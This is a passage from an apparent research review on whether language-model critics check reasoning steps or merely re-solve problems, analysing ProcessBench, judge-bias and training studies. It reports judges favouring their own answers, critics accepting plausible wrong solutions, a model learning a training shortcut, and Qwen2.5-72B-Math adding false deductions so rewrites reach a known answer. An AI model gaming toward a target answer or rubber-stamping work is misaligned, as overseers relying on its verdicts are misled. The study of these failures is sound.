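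A pure re-solver's answer doesn't depend on who wrote the candidate solution. If Qwen2.5-72B had produced these numbers by re-solving, its own answer would have matched Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answer 32% of the time and Qwen3-32B's 83% of the time. It could then have answered at most 17% of the items correctly, and it would have rejected most correct solutions to the same problems. But the critics in this study accepted correct solutions at rates mostly above 70%, although Zhou and colleagues measured those rates on a different selection of problems.

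Shared mistakes could explain some of the fall, since problems that all 15 models get wrong probably include many with a tempting wrong answer. Similar models may also fail in similar ways, and both of these come from Alibaba's Qwen series. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that critics which were better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. (It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families.) But similarity within a family can't explain all of the fall, because Zhou and colleagues found that the true negative rate fell with stronger authors for nearly all the critics, in all three subject areas. It also fell for the two reasoning models.

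Their own explanation is that strong models' mistakes are harder to see. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or slip in their arithmetic, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Two cases with the same critic and the same problem show the difference. In the problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which has probability 25/36, or if both are 2, which has probability 1/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

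Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction, worked out 13/18 for itself and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution missed the case where both numbers are 2. This time Qwen2.5-72B followed the solution step by step instead of solving the problem itself, repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, and accepted the answer of 25/36. It had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's solution, so an independent attempt would probably have caught the mistake.

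This is only one pair of cases. For wider support, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in 98,782 wrong solutions, and found fewer in those written by stronger models. They counted self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers as surface errors. Missing answers are ambiguous evidence, since a critic that re-solves the problem would also reject a solution with no answer to compare with its own.

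Wrong solutions often contain no visible slips. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that looks for faults in the equations a model writes down, and found that 67.1% of failed solutions contained no false equation. A critic that only checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with these solutions. To reject them, it would also have to compare the equations with the problem, or solve the problem itself.

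The high acceptance of strong models' mistakes is therefore better explained by critics being misled by a coherent solution than by critics re-solving the problem. This is also a failure of checking, because a critic can comment on every step and still assess little more than whether each one sounds plausible.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some of what a model does may never appear in its writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at an intermediate step of models' own reasoning and let the models continue. In the example they print, the reasoning carries the mistake through to a conclusion of 20 dollars. The model then gives the correct final answer, 18 dollars, without mentioning a mistake.

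Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 series recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made more of its corrections openly, but still recovered silently in 20.1% of cases. Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. Based on Phan and colleagues' figures for unaltered GSM8K runs, the models recovered silently in about 5% to 11% of cases where their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion.

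The models might have noticed the mistake, remembered the answer or solved the problem again without showing the work. Phan and colleagues tested the last two possibilities. The models still recovered on newly made problems that could not have been in the training data, which counts against recall. They also recovered when the researchers hid the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning to work from, and when the researchers made the final answer begin with a phrase referring back to that reasoning. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the mistake internally.

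The evidence against re-solving is weaker than the evidence against recall. Reasoning usually restates the quantities in a problem, so a model may be able to solve it again even without the question. An opening phrase also doesn't force a model to rely on what came before. Re-solving could also explain why models rarely recover from natural mistakes. These mistakes occur on problems that are hard for the model, where a second attempt is also likely to fail, while Phan and colleagues put most of the artificial mistakes into problems the model could already solve.

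They also looked for this ability in the models' activations, the numbers a network's layers compute as it runs. They subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in runs where the model had silently recovered, and called the difference a critique vector. For one model, the words most closely associated with this vector include "Wait", "but" and "however".

Adding the vector while the models acted as critics on ProcessBench improved their accuracy on flawed solutions by 5%, and subtracting it reduced their accuracy. The critics had to name the wrong step, so this is evidence that they didn't just get better at comparing final answers. In one printed example from another benchmark, the altered model did check the reasoning in the ordinary sense, redoing a single sum and finding that 9 + 20 is 29, where the solution had 30. But the vector could work by making the model more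 doubtful in general, and a doubtful critic might just as easily solve the whole problem again.

### What the written reasoning can prove

A solution in a critic's output shows that the model produced one, but not that the verdict depended on it. The critic may have decided earlier and solved the problem only as confirmation. In the continued fraction case, R1-Qwen-14B had found the faulty step before it began its numerical calculation. The absence of a solution is even weaker evidence of how the critic reached its verdict, because Phan and colleagues' results show that a model can reach a correct answer that contradicts everything it has written.

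An older result shows that a model can check an answer correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Checking a proposed expression only requires calculating its value. With no further instructions, GPT-4 tended to respond with incorrect suggestions of its own. Stechly and colleagues then told it to evaluate the proposed expression first, and gave it expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% correct, so for at least 2.5% it calculated the right value and still gave the wrong verdict.

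Step-by-step comments are also weak evidence that a model checked the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B commented on every step of the flawed solution about primes and found no error. In an output that Khalifa and colleagues print, R1-Qwen-14B questioned several steps of a geometry solution but accepted it on the grounds that it reached the correct answer.

Researchers can test whether a critic is checking the steps or re-solving the problem by changing what the critic sees. They can replace a sound step with a false one and leave the final answer alone. If the verdict never changes, the critic is not using that step, even if its critique discusses the step. Withholding all the steps is a cruder version of the same test. Researchers could also alter the critic's own solution halfway through its output. If the verdict changed to match the altered answer, the critic would have been relying on re-solving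 in that case.

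## How closely do critique scores follow solving scores?

Many researchers have compared critique scores with solving scores. They can compare across models, to see whether the models that solve more problems are also better critics, or across items, to see whether a model judges solutions better when it can solve the problem itself. A critic that re-solves the problem would show both patterns, but so would a good critic that reads every step, so the size and shape of the link are more informative than whether there is one.

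### Across models

*JudgeBench*, an early benchmark (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), tests whether critics can tell which of two responses is objectively correct, using pairs built from existing difficult datasets. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, did only slightly better than random guessing. Zhou and colleagues credit the benchmark with showing that a model's ability to judge pairs correlates with its ability to solve the same problems.

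Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compared the solving and judging scores of 11 models. Each model answered the questions, then compared its own response with one from each of seven other models, without being told who wrote which. Judging scores counted only the pairs in which exactly one response was correct. The Pearson correlation (r) between solving and judging scores was 0.795 on 500 MATH problems, 0.708 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 0.899 on a set of programming tasks. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear trend.

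These correlations are partly built into the design, because one response in every pair is the judge's own. If a judge always chose its own response, its opponent solved half of the problems, and the two succeeded independently, the judge would pick the correct response exactly as often as it solves problems. Across a group of such judges, r would be 1 even though none of them evaluated the responses. A re-solver would behave in much the same way, since it would usually reach its earlier answer again and pick the response that matches.

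The strongest solver in the group, Qwen2.5-72B, came fairly close to this. When its own response to a MATH problem was wrong and the other was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time. This rarely lowered its score, because when it preferred its own response in the scored pairs, that response was correct 96.57% of the time. Together, the two figures imply that its own response was the correct one in roughly 96% or more of the scored pairs, so it would have scored about the same by always choosing its own response.

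Re-solving would explain the 86%, but so would a judge's preference for its own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, note that a judge may vote badly on questions it gets wrong, no matter which model wrote the responses. They therefore compare a judge's votes on its own responses with its votes on another model's, and estimate that accounting for this confound could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that judges chose their own wrong responses less often when they wrote out longer reasoning first. The longer reasoning may have helped them check the responses, or solve the problem better on a second attempt.

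Zhou and colleagues avoided the built-in link by having each of their 15 models judge solutions from all 15. They still found a strong overall correlation between a model's solving rate and its balanced accuracy as a critic, but the relationship changed when they grouped the problems by difficulty.

A re-solver gives us something to compare these shapes with. The earlier formula for its balanced accuracy can be rewritten as

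balanced accuracy = (1 − c)/2 + p(1 + c)/2

where p is the solving rate and c is the chance of repeating the candidate's wrong answer. If c is the same for every model, this is a straight line that rises with p.

On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, critique scores rose almost linearly with solving scores (r above 0.9 in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning). Re-solving predicts this pattern, but so do many other explanations.

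The hard problems, with average solving rates of 10% to 30%, fit much worse. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose a little until a critic's solving rate reached 0.1 to 0.2, then levelled off at about 0.65. A re-solver with a solving rate of 0.2 can score at most 0.60, even if it never repeats a candidate's mistake. The weaker critics therefore did somewhat better than re-solving would normally allow, though differences in difficulty within the group could raise the limit a little. The stronger solvers didn't pull ahead, although re-solving would have gained them at least half a point of balanced accuracy for every point of solving rate.

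The results on hard verbal reasoning problems also fit poorly with the re-solving account. Critics scored below chance on these problems, and Zhou and colleagues suggest re-solving as the reason. But if re-solving were the main cause, better solvers should have been better critics on these problems, and they found no meaningful relationship between solving and critique scores. The models' solving rates may have been too similar for one to appear.

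On easy problems, critique scores had a linear relationship with solving rates up to a solving rate of about 0.9. Above that, models with nearly equal solving rates had widely different critique scores. Zhou and colleagues advise testing strong models as critics instead of relying on their solving rates. This advice matters more now than in 2025, because the best models solve nearly all of GSM8K and MATH.

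Critique scores also follow solving scores only loosely when critics have to find the mistake. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to name the first wrong step in incorrect solutions, and separately measured how many of the underlying problems each model could solve. We calculated the correlation (r) between the two scores across the six models. It is about −0.05, or almost no linear relationship, on the easier set of 1,002 solutions to GSM8K problems, and about 0.54 on the harder set of 2,077 solutions to MATH problems.

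One model accounts for much of the correlation's weakness on the harder set. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers tuned for solving mathematics, solved 87% of the problems, more than any other model, but found the first wrong step in only 22% of the solutions. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google tuned for teaching, solved 85% of the problems and found the first wrong step in 43% of the solutions. Without Qwen2.5-72B-Math, r rises to about 0.90. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, but these two show that models with nearly equal solving scores can differ by a factor of two as critics.

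Some critics score lower than they would by re-solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. On answer-labelled items, a critic that re-solves each problem scores at least as high as its solving rate. So if both tests use the same problems in the same proportions, a critic that judges less accurately than it solves must be giving wrong verdicts on some problems it can solve.

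### Across items

Correlations across models don't show which items a critic gets right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the models also served as judges, so the experts' marks showed which questions each judge could answer itself.

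Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When GPT-4o judged single responses, kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. When it chose between a correct and an incorrect response, the figures were 0.78 and 0.30. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, and hard questions get more incorrect ones. The paired test is the fairer comparison because its mix is always even.

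Krumdick and colleagues then repeated the test with the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference. This comes close to making the judge re-solve the problem, since it judges against its own solution. The table gives kappa for the paired test.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer given | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, own answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
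| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Every judge did better on the questions it had solved when it was given its own answer as the reference, and none did better on the questions it hadn't solved. Some of the changes are within the margin of error, but nearly all point the same way. If the judges had already been re-solving every question, seeing their own answers should have changed little. So they were probably re-solving only some of the time, or giving their own answers only some weight.

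A correct reference written by a person raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on questions it had not solved. GPT-4o could evidently follow the responses well enough to judge them but lacked the right answer. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references edited to be wrong, the judges rejected many correct responses. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. Judges do compare responses with a plausible answer when they have one, although here the researchers supplied it.

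Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison in *Is PRM Necessary?*, with far more items. They had four models solve the problems behind all 3,400 ProcessBench items and judge the candidate solutions. For each model, they counted correct and incorrect judgements separately for problems it had solved and problems it had not. The table converts their totals to percentages. Its last column gives the phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation for two yes-or-no variables, which here are whether the model solved the problem and whether its judgement was correct.

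| Critic | Items whose problem it solved | Correct judgements when solved | Correct judgements when unsolved | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 73% | 31% | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 78% | 61% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 82% | 69% | 0.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 78% | 83% | 72% | 0.12 |

All four models judged candidate solutions better when they had solved the problem themselves. The gap is 42 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, but only 11 to 16 points for the three reasoning models. Even when QwQ-32B failed to solve a problem, it judged the candidate solution correctly nearly three-quarters of the time.

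### An apparent conflict

Feng and colleagues conclude that solving and judging are strongly correlated and "intrinsically linked", but Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that solving ability has little bearing on finding errors. Srivatsa and colleagues also found that the correlation (phi) between solving and finding errors across items was below 0.2 for every model and prompt, including the prompts that supplied a reference solution.

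Much of the disagreement comes from reading a small p-value as a large effect. Feng and colleagues ran a chi-square test, whose p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if solving and judging were unrelated. Over all 3,400 items, the p-value was so small for every model that they print it as zero. But with that many items, any phi above about 0.034 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test shows that a link exists but doesn't measure how strong it is. Three of the four phi values are below 0.2, as Srivatsa and colleagues found.

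Having few items can also leave a gap statistically insignificant. On the 1,000 MATH items in ProcessBench, QwQ-32B correctly judged 85% of the items whose problem it had solved and 74% of those whose problem it hadn't. This gap is about as large as the one over all items, but its p-value was 0.125 because QwQ-32B had failed to solve the problem for only 27 items.

The remaining model, Qwen2.5-32B, has a phi of 0.42. The mix of items probably matters here. Srivatsa and colleagues used only incorrect solutions, while ProcessBench also includes correct ones, which are much easier for a critic that tends to accept any solution. Qwen2.5-32B has this tendency, scoring 93% to 98% on correct solutions but only 24% to 49% on flawed ones across the four parts of ProcessBench.

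This tendency alone can create a link between solving and judging. Suppose a critic correctly judges 95% of correct solutions and 35% of flawed ones, whether or not it can solve the problem. The problems it solves tend to be easier, so more of their candidate solutions are correct, say 60%, compared with 20% for the problems it doesn't solve. The critic then judges 71% of candidates correctly on the problems it solves (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.35) and 47% on the others. If it solves half of the problems, phi is about 0.24, even though its own solutions played no part in its judgements.

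QwQ-32B is more even, scoring 84% to 97% on correct solutions and 71% to 84% on flawed ones. Using 90% and 78% in the same example shrinks the gap between solved and unsolved problems from 24 points to about 5. So part of the difference in phi between Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning models may come from how readily they accept solutions, not how much they rely on solving. We can't estimate the size of that part from an invented mix. Feng and colleagues would need to publish separate counts for correct and flawed solutions.

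Srivatsa and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which errors a critic would locate. Whether the critic had solved the problem contributed only 1.1% of the predictive weight, compared with 13.1% for the error's position in the solution and 7.2% for its type. The largest contribution, 17.9%, came from how closely the wording of the reference solution, or of a corrected version of the student's work, matched the student's steps before the error.

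But random forests tend to favour features with many possible values, and having solved the problem is a yes-or-no feature. Other features, such as how complicated the problem is, probably carry some of the same information. Srivatsa and colleagues use F1 to measure the forest's fit, and its score of 0.996 is high enough to suggest that it may have partly memorized the data. The phi coefficients are simpler and deserve more weight.

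### What a correlation can't show

Suppose a critic reads the steps of a solution and never re-solves the problem. It judges 90% of solutions to easy problems correctly, but only 60% of solutions to hard ones. On its own, it solves 95% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones. Half of the problems are easy, and within each difficulty level, whether it solves a problem is independent of whether it judges the solution correctly. It will still judge 83% of solutions correctly on problems it has solved and 62% on the rest, because most of the problems it solves are easy. The phi coefficient between solving and judging correctly is about 0.23, higher than for any of the three reasoning models in Feng and colleagues' table.

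Sorting the items by source removes some of the effect of difficulty. Among the OlympiadBench items, QwQ-32B judged 82% correctly when it had solved the problem and 76% when it hadn't. Among the OmniMath items, the figures were 78% and 66%. But problems from a single source still vary widely in difficulty, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of having solved the problem.

General ability also confounds comparisons across models. A larger or better-trained model usually knows more mathematics and makes fewer arithmetic errors, which helps it both write solutions and find faults in someone else's. We should therefore expect good solvers to be good critics even if none of them re-solves the problem.

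A weak correlation between critique and solving scores doesn't rule out re-solving. Researchers normally test solving in a separate run from critiquing, and a model that solves a problem half the time may solve it in the solving run but fail to solve it as a critic. Its verdict could depend completely on its attempt as a critic and still correlate only weakly with the recorded result.

Even so, the scores can be evidence that a critic does more than re-solve the problem. On a balanced, answer-labelled test with c = 0.3, a critic that only re-solves is right on just 35% of the items whose problems it fails to solve, because it rejects all the correct solutions and 70% of the wrong ones. Such a critic would struggle to reach QwQ-32B's 72% on unsolved problems unless the recorded attempts were very unreliable. ProcessBench also requires the critic to name the first wrong step, which a failed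 solution does little to identify. Qwen2.5-32B's 31% is closer to what a re-solver would score, but its tendency to accept solutions could explain much of that result.

The kinds of mistakes a critic makes would be stronger evidence of re-solving. When a re-solver gets a problem wrong, it rejects correct solutions but still rejects most incorrect ones. Difficulty alone should make a critic worse at judging both, or leave it closer to guessing. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate results for correct and incorrect candidates on the problems the critic failed to solve. Feng and colleagues published totals that combine the two, and Srivatsa and colleagues used no correct solutions.

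Researchers could learn more by recording the critic's own answer instead of only whether it was right. For example, a critic might miss the word "half" in the baker's problem, count all 18 remaining rolls as sold in the afternoon, and get 126 dollars. If it judges solutions by re-solving the problem, it will reject a correct solution that ends in 117 and a wrong one that ends in 144, but accept a wrong one that ends in 126. The problem and the critic are the same in all three cases, so neither difficulty nor general ability can explain the different verdicts.

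A critic that reads the steps might also accept the 126 if the solution contains the same misreading. Researchers can guard against this by giving the critic a solution that reaches 126 through a different mistake, such as correctly counting 9 rolls sold in the afternoon but pricing them at 2 dollars each instead of 1. A critic that reads the steps will probably notice the wrong price, but one that re-solves the problem will accept the solution because the totals match.

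## Does better solving make a better critic?

Correlations between solving and critique scores can't show that one causes the other. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to solve more problems, or gave them the solution, and then measured how their critiques changed. If critics worked purely by re-solving, both changes should greatly improve their verdicts.

### Training models to solve

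Feng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model that can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. The tasks were mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17K, which have answers that a program can check. The reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a penalty for overlong responses, so the model got no practice in judging solutions.

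During training, the model's step-level F1 on ProcessBench rose along with its solving accuracy on all four parts of the benchmark. On the GSM8K and MATH parts, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. Feng and colleagues infer that the model learned to recognise valid reasoning before it mastered producing it.

Re-solving can't easily explain why F1 rose first, but better instruction-following might. Base models often ignore the question or answer in the wrong format, and a little reinforcement learning can fix this. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, recognised only 29% to 45% of the correct solutions, depending on the part of ProcessBench, and had an average F1 of 32.6. A base model that starts near that level could gain many points without learning any mathematics. A control run that rewarded only the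 format would show how much of the rise came from this.

Fan and colleagues gave the same kind of training to a much stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on the same problems. Its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Another copy of the model, trained only on verdicts, reached 77.7. The table compares these models on ProcessBench and on two recent high-school competitions, AIME and HMMT.

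| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| Same, after solver training | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
| Same, after verdict training | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 33.3% | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.3 |
| Same, after verdict training | 80.8% | 54.6% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7% | 74.2% | 80.3 |

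This is a weak test because the solver training barely improved the model's solving. Fan and colleagues averaged four attempts at each of AIME's 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain amounts to three more correct answers out of 120. The model's HMMT score fell. The experiment therefore can't show how a large improvement in solving would affect critique.

Other rows of the table fit the idea that better solvers are better critics. GooseReason-4B-Instruct solved more of the AIME problems than the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and its F1 was 9 points higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on both competitions, and its F1 was 20 points higher. These models may differ in many other ways, though, so this is another correlation.

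A third experiment used older instruction-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another to judge its own solutions. They had both copies judge solutions written by a different model. Training to solve problems changed the accuracy of these judgments by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training to judge solutions improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

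Solver training improved the largest model's verdicts nearly as much as training on verdicts did. It barely improved the smallest model's verdicts, but it didn't make that model much better at solving either. Its majority-vote score on 500 MATH problems rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

All three groups trained their solvers on DAPO-Math-17K, so the choice of problems can't explain why their results differ. The starting model probably matters more. Feng and colleagues' base model had much room to improve at both mathematics and following instructions, while Fan and colleagues' model already solved more than half of the AIME problems and had less to gain from the same data. The experiments show that another round of solver training doesn't reliably produce a better critic, but they don't rule out a large effect of solving on critique.

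### Training models to judge

Verdict training provides clearer evidence that a model can become a better critic without becoming a better solver. Fan and colleagues used only 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set and never rewarded the step labels, but the gains in F1 extended to harder problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's F1 rose from 63.6 to 74.5 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and from 58.1 to 69.0 on the OmniMath part. Better solving can't easily explain these gains, since the model's AIME score stayed the same and its HMMT score fell.

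Some of the improvement probably came from learning what the task requires. Before verdict training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had an F1 of only 52.1 on GSM8K items, compared with 70.1 on the harder MATH items. A model that solves 80% of AIME problems can do grade-school arithmetic, so weak mathematics doesn't explain the low GSM8K score. Verdict training raised that score to 89.5. Khalifa and colleagues had seen something similar when a short round of training turned many unusable outputs into good judgements.

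The improvement also depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct output its labels directly, training raised F1 by only 0.7 points and made verdicts less accurate. This fits their argument that the reasoning carries information about the steps, but it could include both checking and re-solving.

They also had two annotators read the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct's feedback on 60 solutions. The model located the first error in 47 of them and explained 38 of those errors correctly. The other nine explanations, about one in five, were wrong or inadequate.

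Fan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging answers during training, but its F1 on ProcessBench, which tests judgements of individual steps, peaked early and then declined. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both and then levelled off. They suggest that the weaker model learned a shortcut, predicting whether a solution was ultimately wrong without properly grounding its judgements of the steps.

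Re-solving would fit this description, but Fan and colleagues don't identify the shortcut, and the model might instead have learned superficial signs of a wrong solution. They recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

Chen and colleagues would have missed this kind of decline, because they scored only verdicts when they tested their models as critics. They did find that training a model to judge could improve its solving. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from the smallest model to the largest, while the copies trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%.

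We should expect this if the models learned to judge by re-solving, since a critic that re-solves problems can earn more reward by getting better at solving them. The training also favoured re-solving. Chen and colleagues discarded any problem if all the model's sampled answers were wrong, so the critic trained only on problems it could sometimes solve. Their notation also suggests that the critic saw the model's answer without the reasoning behind it, in which case it could do little except re-solve the problem.

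Fan and colleagues' critics saw complete solutions and had to label the steps, which may be why verdict training did so little to improve their solving. The amount of training may matter too. Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds of 128 judgements each, and the total of 128,000 is 40 times the number of solutions Fan and colleagues used.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that looks more like checking. They had GPT-4.1 write the beginning of a solution, with mistakes inserted, for each of 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The copy trained to judge reached the correct answer more often than the original model, while the copy trained to solve did only slightly better than the original. But a model could also succeed by ignoring the faulty beginning and starting again.

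### Giving the critic the solution

Researchers can also remove the need to solve the problem by putting the solution in the prompt. Srivatsa and colleagues did this with their six critics. In one version, the prompt contained only the problem and the incorrect solution. A second version added the reference solution. In a third, the critic first used the reference to rewrite the incorrect solution, changing only what was wrong, and this rewrite then replaced the reference in the prompt. The table gives the share of first errors each critic located in solutions to grade-school problems and to harder problems from the PRM800K dataset.

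| Critic | Grade-school: no help | Reference | Own rewrite | PRM800K: no help | Reference | Own rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
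| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A critic with the reference solution doesn't need to solve the problem, but even with it, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the first errors on the grade-school set and more than half on PRM800K. On the grade-school set, 53% of its wrong picks were one step away from the first error, so it named the right step or one next to it about 83% of the time.

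A reference solution is hard to use when its method differs from that of the solution under review. In one of Srivatsa and colleagues' examples, about the number of kitchens on a space station, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps. The reference takes three, and the two share no intermediate values until the student's fourth step. The rewritten solution keeps the student's method, so the first place it differs from the student's solution should be where the mistake is.

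Rewriting may help partly because a model has to find the mistake before it can change only what is wrong. It also let the critics work through the solution in writing, while the other prompts asked only for the step number. The small gains from the reference may therefore be partly due to a format that left no room for reasoning. A current reasoning model with the same reference would probably do better.

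Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on the grade-school set with the reference, and worse still with its own rewrite, scoring barely above the 18.3% expected from random guessing. Srivatsa and colleagues found that its rewrites often kept the student's first mistake and added false deductions later so that the solution still ended in the known answer. In their printed example, the rewrite gives several contradictory values for x. The model solved that problem correctly on its own, including the step the student got wrong. When rewriting, it seems to have treated the known answer as a target to reach.

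Feng and colleagues ran a similar test but gave each critic its own solution to the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (They report 63.9, but the scores for the four parts average 58.8.) The improvement was largest where the model was best at solving. It could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems, and the share of flawed solutions in which it located the first error rose from 43.0% to 72.9%. On OmniMath, where it solved about 40% of the problems, that share rose only from 22.4% to 24.5%.

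The same change made Qwen2.5-32B accept fewer correct solutions. On MATH items, its acceptance rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9%. Re-solvers make this kind of mistake, so seeing its own solution probably made Qwen2.5-32B act more like a re-solver. It can't have been relying much on re-solving before, or its own solution would have added little new information.

The average F1 of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell by one to three points when they saw their own solutions. Feng and colleagues think these models had already learned to evaluate reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the extra solution only added noise. But the models may have already been solving each problem while they thought about the verdict. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the models a plausible wrong solution and checking whether their verdicts follow it.

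### Strong solvers that judge poorly

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is a strong solver but was a poor critic on ProcessBench, which suggests that critique takes more than solving ability. On GSM8K problems, which are about the easiest in the benchmark, it accepted every correct solution but located the first error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. Its average F1 was 19.9. The 72-billion-parameter version averaged 45.5, compared with 61.2 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

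These models lack practice in judging more than they lack mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the same series, is a process reward model, trained to score each step of a solution. It averaged 73.5 in Feng and colleagues' comparison, far above the solver of the same size.

Newer models can also score lower than older ones. Fan and colleagues report an average ProcessBench F1 of 87.9 for o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, but 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus, both from 2026. However, they don't state whether the newer models could think at length before answering, and the name GPT-5.4-Instruct suggests that it couldn't. The o1-mini scores are also identical to those in Feng and colleagues' earlier paper, so they probably come from a different test run than the newer models' scores. The comparison is better evidence of how much thinking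 at length helps a critic than of any decline in newer models.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper, found that models were less accurate at judging solutions than at solving problems. They commonly accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and missed small, local errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria improved their judgements, which again suggests that part of the problem is how they approach the task.

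A test in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) shows both a failure to judge and a result that re-solving can't explain. The test used questions with one correct and one incorrect solution each, chosen from those left over after Gemini 1.5 Pro had tried to pick out its own correct solutions. It also included a few solutions that reached the right answer through serious errors. Critics judged the solutions one at a time.

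GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions and rejected 31.0% of those with wrong answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56%, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 84%. When GPT-4o was given both solutions together and had to choose between them, it was right only 43.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues selected items that another model had already failed on, so these scores don't represent how critics do on ordinary solutions.

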